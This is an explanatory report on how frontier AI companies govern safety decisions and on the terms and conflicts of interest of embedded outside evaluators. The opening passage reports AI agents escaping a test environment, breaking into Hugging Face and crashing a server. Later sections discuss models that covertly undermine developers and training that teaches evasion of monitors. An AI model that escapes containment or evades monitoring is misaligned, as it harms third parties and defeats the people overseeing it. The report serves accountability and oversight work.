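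The power to halt releases also helps little against dangers that arise before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. The committee's authority covers model development as well as release. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether restarting a test needed the committee's approval.

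OpenAI has since added an earlier checkpoint. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the GPT-6 Astra model describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must go through before staff use it internally. This creates a defined point, well before launch, at which a model can be stopped. But the company still runs this process, and its value depends on who sets the passing standard and who can waive it.

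#### How the thresholds worked in practice

OpenAI's experience with Astra also shows what a defined trigger can do without an independent reviewer. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its framework. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A trigger that requires proof of danger rewards a company for not looking very hard. A "cannot rule out" trigger reduces that incentive by requiring the company to act while it is still uncertain.

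But the framework contained no specific safeguards for a critical model. OpenAI had promised to update the document before any model reached that level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and said the model met the critical threshold. The company had considerably strengthened its protections by then, but it was deciding which protections were sufficient while it prepared the launch.

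Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. These costly decisions count against the view that a company will always launch when it can. But a reviewer's veto matters most when managers want to go ahead, and the decisions are weaker evidence about blocking roles because OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

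### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic gives the job to one member of staff, the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Under the 2025 version of that policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer also received staff reports of possible violations and had to inform the board of serious ones.

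On paper, then, the officer could refuse. But Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in 2024, is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee and probably hears about problems sooner, but also owns part of the company and helps to run the work under review. Kaplan would not qualify as independent under audit committee rules, which exclude employees altogether.

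Anthropic also decides when its safety commitments apply. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, so it launched the model with stronger safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped an earlier promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. That may be true, but a commitment the company can withdraw is weakest when keeping it would most hurt the business.

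The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power is less direct, and better suited to changing who runs Anthropic than to stopping a particular decision. Its trustees, who hold no shares in the company, choose their own successors and elect a majority of the board. They cannot veto a launch. If the board ignored a serious danger, the trustees could replace some of the directors, but a launch planned for two weeks' time would happen before the new directors could review it.

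The trust has used its power to elect directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Anthropic has disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Shareholders could use this to correct a trust that behaved badly, but it leaves the final say with people who gain from launches.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

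The other large developers mostly leave the power to stop a launch with executives. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the company to release a model that has reached a danger threshold only after a governance body has accepted the written case that it is safe. Two such bodies are the Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs have included the chief operating officer, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. These councils can withhold approval, but their members are senior insiders.

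Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) leaves decisions about the riskiest models to executive officers or their delegates. It places the process under the company's normal board oversight and internal audit, and gives staff a protected way to report concerns.

Microsoft has also had a Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI to review major models before release. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied the report, then confirmed that the tests had used the model and that the board had approved them only afterwards. The test was small and caused no known harm, but it shows that requiring a board's approval doesn't prevent a launch if engineers can switch the product on without it.

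This suggests making the block technical as well as legal. A company could set up its release system so that nobody can offer a new model to users until the reviewer enters a separate key. Companies already protect their most valuable files in similar ways, sometimes requiring several people to authorise access.

Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome if the risk could not be reduced, and it would not release a model in the next category down. But senior decision-makers within the company, not independent reviewers, review the assessment and decide which category a model belongs in.

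| Reviewer | Appointed by | What it can stop | Who can overrule it | Use on public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Nothing, it recommends | Chief executive or delegate | Does not apply |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Releases and other company actions on safety | No manager, though the nonprofit's board sets its powers | Two formal requests for delay |
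| Anthropic, responsible scaling officer | Company | Releases that need the officer's agreement | Board can change the policy | No known refusal |
| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Nothing directly | Large majority of shareholders can change its powers | Has elected directors |
| Google DeepMind, safety councils | Company | Releases above a danger threshold | Not specified | No known refusal |
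| Microsoft, executive officers | Company | Releases of the riskiest models | Board | No known refusal, one test before joint board's approval |
| Meta, senior decision-makers | Company | Release or further development | Not specified | No known refusal |

The lack of known refusals has several possible explanations. The prospect of a veto may lead staff to fix problems before anyone has to refuse, companies may keep refusals secret, or reviewers may simply never refuse. Each explanation calls for a different response, and a company could help readers tell them apart by publishing how many launches its reviewer examined, delayed and rejected each year.

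Fan and Nguyen, writing in a Harvard law journal, propose changing corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. A legal requirement would stop companies from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. But it would not by itself make the committee effective, as the failure of Enron's audit committee illustrates.

### Internal audit

A committee of part-time directors that can block decisions needs someone inside the company to tell it when to act. Schuett (2023) argues in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that AI developers should give this task to an internal audit team. The team works full-time for the company but reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee, instead of to management.

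Schuett places internal audit in a standard model of corporate risk control with three lines. The first line is the engineers who build a model and manage its risks. The second is a specialist risk team that advises and challenges them. Internal audit is the third, and it checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. In the launch example, auditors would find out how many series of tests the staff ran, whether anyone changed the marking scheme after seeing the results, and whether the officer who approved the launch had seen the two bad series. They would not repeat the tests on all 200 answers.

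Schuett expects three benefits from auditors, who could identify safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer whistleblowers a place to report concerns. The last two address the information problem most directly. OpenAI's committee cannot be expected to ask for incident logs that it does not know exist, but an auditor who reads such logs every week could tell the committee about them.

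Schuett also acknowledges serious limits. Audits slow a company down, senior managers can gain control of the team, and auditors may not recognise a bad practice in a field this new. The last problem may be the most difficult, because experts still disagree about how to tell whether an AI model is hiding its abilities, whereas an accountant can check a set of accounts against detailed rules.

Internal auditors also remain employees, so they have an interest in the company's success. If they report to the board, the executive who wants the launch has no say in their pay and promotion, but they still own shares in the company. An AI company that creates such a team should at least have the board committee approve the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal. Boeing's experience suggests protecting ordinary members of the team in the same way, since they can be pressured through a salary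 review.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026, and the dispute that followed illustrates why protection from dismissal needs a procedure. None of the three could block a launch, but two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

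*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the three's accounts of why they were fired. Korbak reports being told, verbally but never in writing, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR". "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang was told the problem was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting, and its technical staff had not acted on a later request to remove it.

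Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. In their joint letter of 8 October, the researchers say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and they deny leaking concerns about Astra to the press. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

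OpenAI rejects this account. It says "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the specific violations.

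Outsiders cannot determine who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect confidential material, and someone who works with an outside evaluator could share too much. It may also have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. The researchers have reputations to defend, and their differing explanations could fit either one motive or several separate violations. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and no neutral reviewer has published an assessment of the evidence.

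Still, OpenAI wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated the alleged violations, judged the result and decided the punishment. Its remaining staff have no way to check whether it did all of this fairly. An employee who tells an evaluator about an awkward fact usually gains nothing personally, so even a small fear of losing a well-paid job is a strong reason to keep quiet. The researchers wrote that the dismissals were already discouraging colleagues from speaking up. They also worried that OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators.

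OpenAI still uses some outside evaluation. In November it agreed to a six-week pilot with the research nonprofit Transluce, whose staff can raise concerns directly with the Safety and Security Committee, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This access gives the evaluators some protection but does not protect OpenAI employees who answer their questions.

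California's law on frontier AI only partly protects such employees. It bars retaliation against certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people with the relevant authority inside the company, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators. An employee whose job includes talking to them may therefore have less protection for doing so than for contacting the government.

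A company could close much of this gap without giving safety staff permanent jobs. It could write down what its contact person may tell an evaluator, and let that person ask for a quick ruling in doubtful cases. If managers wanted to dismiss the contact person during an evaluation or soon afterwards, a board committee would first examine the evidence, hear from the contact person and the evaluator, and record the reasons for its decision. Managers could still suspend the contact person's access immediately if they suspected a dangerous leak. The committee would then consider the evaluator's account of what the contact person had disclosed and decide whether the suspicion justified dismissal.

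## The terms on which outside evaluators work inside AI companies

An outside evaluator has no salary or promotion to lose at the company it assesses, but it can work there only on terms the company accepts. Those terms determine how many of the six levers the company still controls. AI companies and evaluators negotiated most of these terms in the second half of 2026.

### From remote testing to working on site

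OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. METR evaluates some models without the developer's involvement, as it did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A developer cannot bias such a test by restricting access or editing the report, but the tester sees only what the public sees.

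In early 2026 METR examined whole companies instead of single models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

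In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and their review did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The report's independence depended on OpenAI choosing not to use that right, and readers could not check whether OpenAI had used it.

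Remote testing also left important questions unanswered. METR could not tell whether OpenAI's training was teaching models to evade the company's monitors, because finding out would require deep access to internal systems. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model.

METR's three-week trial at Anthropic in March was the first attempt to examine such systems from inside. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues point out that the two organisations could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data.

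The companies then promised much more. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the pledges as part of a wider call by company leaders to control the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step.

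### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published its open letter on the minimum conditions for this work. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for five things:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No leading AI company should own or govern them, or have other significant business with them.
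- Companies should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence. Companies may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and the evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
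- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also include the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, who signed in a personal capacity. Both organisations later made agreements with OpenAI, so some signatories had a stake in companies adopting the practice. This matters less because the conditions restrict evaluators as well as companies.

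The letter's proposals would weaken the company's control over what evaluators see and publish, but the company could still choose among independent evaluators. Evaluators would not gain the power to stop a launch. They could take a serious finding straight to the board, but the board could ignore it.

### What AEF-1 requires

The letter names AEF-1 as one example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, were early adopters.

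Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", the company whose AI is under review, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A firm owned by OpenAI would fail this condition if it assessed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman objects that the clause does not expressly stop a rival from controlling the evaluator. For example, this section alone would not stop Anthropic from controlling a firm that assessed OpenAI, and Section 2.4(3) would only require the evaluator to disclose Anthropic's shareholding.

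Section 2.4 requires evaluators to have clearly disclosed conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. It also includes more specific questions, such as the one about current employment in section 2.4(5).

The general duty to disclose potential conflicts is much wider than the question about current employment. An evaluator negotiating for a job would have to disclose that even after truthfully answering "No" to the question. Bak-Coleman's objection about pending job offers is therefore stronger against the checklist than against the standard as a whole. The checklist still matters because evaluators have to decide for themselves which other conflicts are relevant, and people who underestimate their own bias will probably leave some out.

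An evaluator can also satisfy section 2.4 by telling readers about a job negotiation and then finishing the assessment. The open letter's terms on payment, access and publication are a demanding benchmark for the agreements companies have actually made.

### The agreements compared

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so its assessment began before the September pledges. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also studied internal data and surveys of Anthropic's staff. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

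On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors:

- Apollo Research is checking whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training.
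- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception, in a six-week pilot due to start in early December.

OpenAI's announcement also includes general protocols on publication, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and discussions with employees. A dash in the table means the comparison is incomplete.

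| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from the company | None, but free model use | – | – | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What evaluators may see | Data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Internal workings of models | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
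| Which employees they may speak to | About 15 interviewed | Approved staff, others once OpenAI is involved | General protocol | General protocol | General protocol |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | General protocol | General protocol | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
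| What evaluators may say about redactions | Whether the company made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | General protocol | General protocol | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Who settles disputes | – | General protocol | General protocol | General protocol | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

OpenAI chose all four organisations. Transluce says each member of its team also needs OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but it could also use a vague security objection to keep out a tester known for being strict. Transluce could make this harder by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and the general reason for each.

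Transluce and METR accept no payment for these assessments, which removes the most obvious reason to please the company, while Anthropic pays Accenture. Free model access is a smaller benefit than a fee because evaluators need it for the work, though METR also uses access from companies for its own research and engineering.

Goodfire's role is harder to classify. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners do not simply want to please OpenAI. But the possibility of another offer could still give Goodfire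 a reason to favor OpenAI, while Anthropic's investment in Goodfire may bias it in the opposite direction. Goodfire could do useful safety work under these conditions, but its public findings deserve less weight than an audit.

### Who decides what evaluators see

METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run and the agreed limits on access. The restriction to one run is less worrying because the run is OpenAI's largest. If OpenAI could choose any run, it might offer one in which the model behaved well. Size is an objective criterion, so using it leaves OpenAI much less room to do this.

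Transluce may ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues recommend a stronger rule, under which evaluators get whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and explains it to them, so the company cannot turn down an awkward request by ignoring it.

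Neither rule helps evaluators who do not know what to ask for. In the example of the company that ran five series of tests and reported three, an evaluator would have to learn about the other two before requesting them. An engineer might mention them in conversation, or the evaluator might find references to them in the company's internal messages. Open-ended access to people and messages can therefore be more useful than another folder of documents.

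At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. But an employee with an awkward fact to report may not want managers to know about the conversation, especially after OpenAI dismissed an employee who had been METR's technical contact. The letter's condition of candid one-to-one communication is meant to prevent this.

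### Attestation and redaction

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can publish it, subject to redaction. If Apollo cannot see the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

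This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, since one employee may not know why a system was off. But it also gives the company a say over the evidence that is hardest to obtain in any other way. The harm depends largely on Apollo's access to records, because with full access Apollo could usually check a claim without OpenAI's help.

Anthropic's redaction right was broader than the letter recommends. The letter lists five kinds of interest that can justify a redaction, whereas Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. Anthropic described its redactions, which covered most of METR's key evidence, as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible because METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and rivals would like to know how Anthropic achieves this. But Anthropic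 was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial interest in what investors read, and readers cannot tell which redactions, if any, served that interest.

The redactions were less damaging because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. METR had the same rights for its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared a private version of its own risk assessment.

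These rights help sceptical readers, who can allow for missing evidence only if they know it is missing. When an evaluator reports that a finding rests on redacted evidence, readers can lower their confidence in that finding. They still do not know whether the redacted evidence would have made the company look better or worse, so they have to trust the evaluator's summary.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo improve on those for the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, only an informal understanding stopped OpenAI from using its review to suppress an unfavourable conclusion. Apollo's published terms bar OpenAI from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI could still give another reason for redacting it, but Apollo can now tell readers how a redaction affected the report.

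One of OpenAI's terms with Transluce seems harder to justify. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. Evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies largely because dangers can arise before release, and this rule keeps Transluce's direct evidence about unreleased models from the public. Delaying publication until OpenAI releases or abandons the model would protect commercial secrets without hiding the results forever.

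The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly if that is not enough. This is an important protection because the committee can halt a release, but the committee, which has the final say in a dispute, is still part of OpenAI.

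### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI says it gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had urged the company in October to keep Altman's promise.

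Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assessments, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be true, because an evaluator might see a very sensitive model and still have no way to learn what worries the engineers who built it.

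OpenAI also told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is true that no agreed standard binds the company, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted them or explained why it would not. Expecting to deepen the relationships is reasonable for a pilot, since both sides are still learning how to work together securely. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the programme and OpenAI's choice of partners but insists that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, made under what it calls the White House Accord.

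In early December, OpenAI and Apollo also disagreed about what OpenAI had promised Apollo. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). The two were still in talks.

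If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI has not given Apollo the access it announced, which included several public and unreleased models for the first stage alone. The access would also be too narrow to answer the agreed questions. One is whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use, which cannot be determined using data from part of one model's training. Chen's reference to "initial" access suggests that OpenAI may intend to provide more later. Without seeing the full agreement and the access requests, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI narrowed the assessment or Apollo expected more than it had secured.

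Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and insufficient for Apollo's task. The memo adds detail to the earlier criticism but does little to confirm it independently, because Von Arx founded the group. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had previously said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, which indicates that an evaluator has little bargaining power when only the company can grant access.

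The dispute is some evidence for publishing the terms. Because OpenAI had announced what Apollo would see, outsiders could compare the announcement with Apollo's complaint within three weeks. If the terms had been secret, Apollo might have had to choose between staying silent and breaking its agreement.

### Job offers, former employers and future access

Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with the rules of scientific journals and finds several gaps. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred within the 48 months before submission, whereas AEF-1's employment question does not cover past employment.

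He gives three examples of this gap in practice. They come largely from public statements by the people and organisations involved:

- One evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic during METR's assessment. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR did tell readers about the conflict.
- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The researcher's own website records the move, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention it.
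- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. The researcher's website and OpenAI's own report on GPT-4o record this connection.

The examples support Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist, but they are not evidence that anyone hid a conflict or softened a finding. METR's disclosure counts somewhat in its favour, since it went further than the question required. The former OpenAI employee is a better example of the problem, because a reader of the checklist would have to look elsewhere to learn of the connection.

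The usual reply is that expertise is scarce, and that many experts gained theirs by working at a leading company. People also move from outside evaluators to AI companies. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, which later dismissed him.

The scarcity of qualified evaluators is a good argument against excluding people with past ties to AI companies, but not against asking them to disclose those ties. Answering a question about jobs and consulting in the past four years would take an evaluator a few minutes and wouldn't exclude anyone with needed expertise. Unlike past ties, job negotiations during an assessment are avoidable, so an organisation could ask its staff to postpone them until they have published the report, or move anyone who starts them to other work.

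Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem of family ties with an invented case. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation that his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of these conflicts. The case is deliberately extreme, and AEF-1's general disclosure clause should cover it. But a specific question about close relatives would be harder to overlook than a general duty to report whatever seems relevant.

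Evaluators' dependence on future access may be the hardest problem to solve, because it affects even those with no financial or family ties to the company. Transluce, for example, intends to follow its six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but has not yet agreed the details with OpenAI. It may therefore be negotiating the terms of that assessment while it writes its report on the pilot. In the misreporting model, the future access is part of *B*, the benefit of pleasing the company. Even an unpaid evaluator may value it highly, since an organisation that studies AI models cannot do much of its work without access to them.

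Apollo's public complaint is some evidence that evaluators will risk their access. Chen replied that OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during the talks, which illustrates how complaining can strain the relationship. Other evaluators may have kept similar complaints to themselves.

A longer agreement would reduce this pressure. A company that promised several years of access before the first assessment began could not make the next visit depend on the findings of the last. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, mainly to keep up with fast-changing systems. If access were also guaranteed, this would remove much of the company's control over future work. None of the OpenAI pilots with a stated length lasts more than four months.

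### Donors and effective altruism

Evaluators that refuse money from AI companies need other funders, and critics object to those funders too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes a network of funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of the movement's donors consider advanced AI a serious threat to humanity and pay for research on preventing it.

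Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support organisations calling themselves independent evaluators. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another Forum member, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a funder in the same network. Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for letting evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

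A donor's shares in an AI company could greatly affect the independence of an evaluator the donor funds. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $5 million a year and owns $1 billion of shares in the company being evaluated. A report that lowers the share price by 1% would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual grant. Even if the donor never mentions this, the evaluator could still worry about losing the next grant.

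The same network could also bias evaluators in the opposite direction. A donor who believes that AI may destroy humanity might welcome an alarming report, and might stop funding an evaluator that kept finding the risks small. Evaluators who share this belief may also see more danger in ambiguous evidence than other experts would. Since a donor can both own shares in AI companies and fear what AI may do, knowing who funds an evaluator does not tell readers which way its findings are likely to be biased.

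Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for evaluations of oil companies. He also cites the evidence on drug companies. The comparison is useful for judging independence in appearance, since many readers would distrust the oil evaluators. It is weaker as evidence of actual bias, because the medical studies mostly concern companies that sponsor research on products like their own. That connection is much more direct than a grant from a charity whose donor owns shares.

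A fair test, taken from METR's own conflict policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks the funding network fails this test. He expects evaluators to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs, but argues that individual actions and intentions do not change the structure. His argument is only partly convincing, because selling shares removes a financial interest, and anyone with the records can confirm it. The sale therefore changes a person's position as well as their intentions, though friendships and shared beliefs remain.

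Evaluators could answer much of the criticism by publishing their large donors' stakes in AI companies and limiting how much of their income comes from any one donor. An evaluator with two equal donors loses half its donations if one leaves, compared with 5% for an evaluator with 20. Having 20 donors would not help if they all belonged to the same movement and wanted the same findings. Replacing donations with direct fees from the companies would probably make the problem worse. Public or pooled funding needs an institution to collect and distribute it.

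### What secrecy can justify

Companies have real secrets to protect, and evaluators mostly accept this. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for sensitive intellectual property. An embedded evaluator may see much more confidential information than a remote tester, including by accident. The evaluator could also uncover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits is understandable, but it is a much weaker reason for secrecy than protecting trade secrets, because finding misconduct is part of the evaluator's job.

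Secrecy is a stronger reason to restrict what evaluators publish than what they see. A company can show evaluators sensitive material under physical controls if they work on site, which is one reason to bring them in. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, vetting them, and requiring a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. These measures reduce the risk of a leak without the company deciding in advance which evidence evaluators may examine.

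Letting outside evaluators read a company's internal messages carries some risk even with safeguards, because evaluators remember what they learn and some go on to assess rivals. The messages can also contain private information about employees and customers. A company could still let evaluators search its safety and engineering channels on a supervised computer while excluding personnel and customer matters. The supervisor should prevent copying but not tell managers what the evaluators searched for, because the searches would reveal which problems the evaluators had begun to suspect.

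## What outside evaluators of AI have found and what changed

The terms of a review show how a company could bias it, but not whether outside evaluators reach different conclusions. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best case for finding out. Anthropic had written a public and a private report on the same subject a few months earlier, so readers can compare three accounts.

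### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

A small team at METR spent 11 weeks studying whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do AI research. The team used staff interviews and internal data. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

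Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can mark. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

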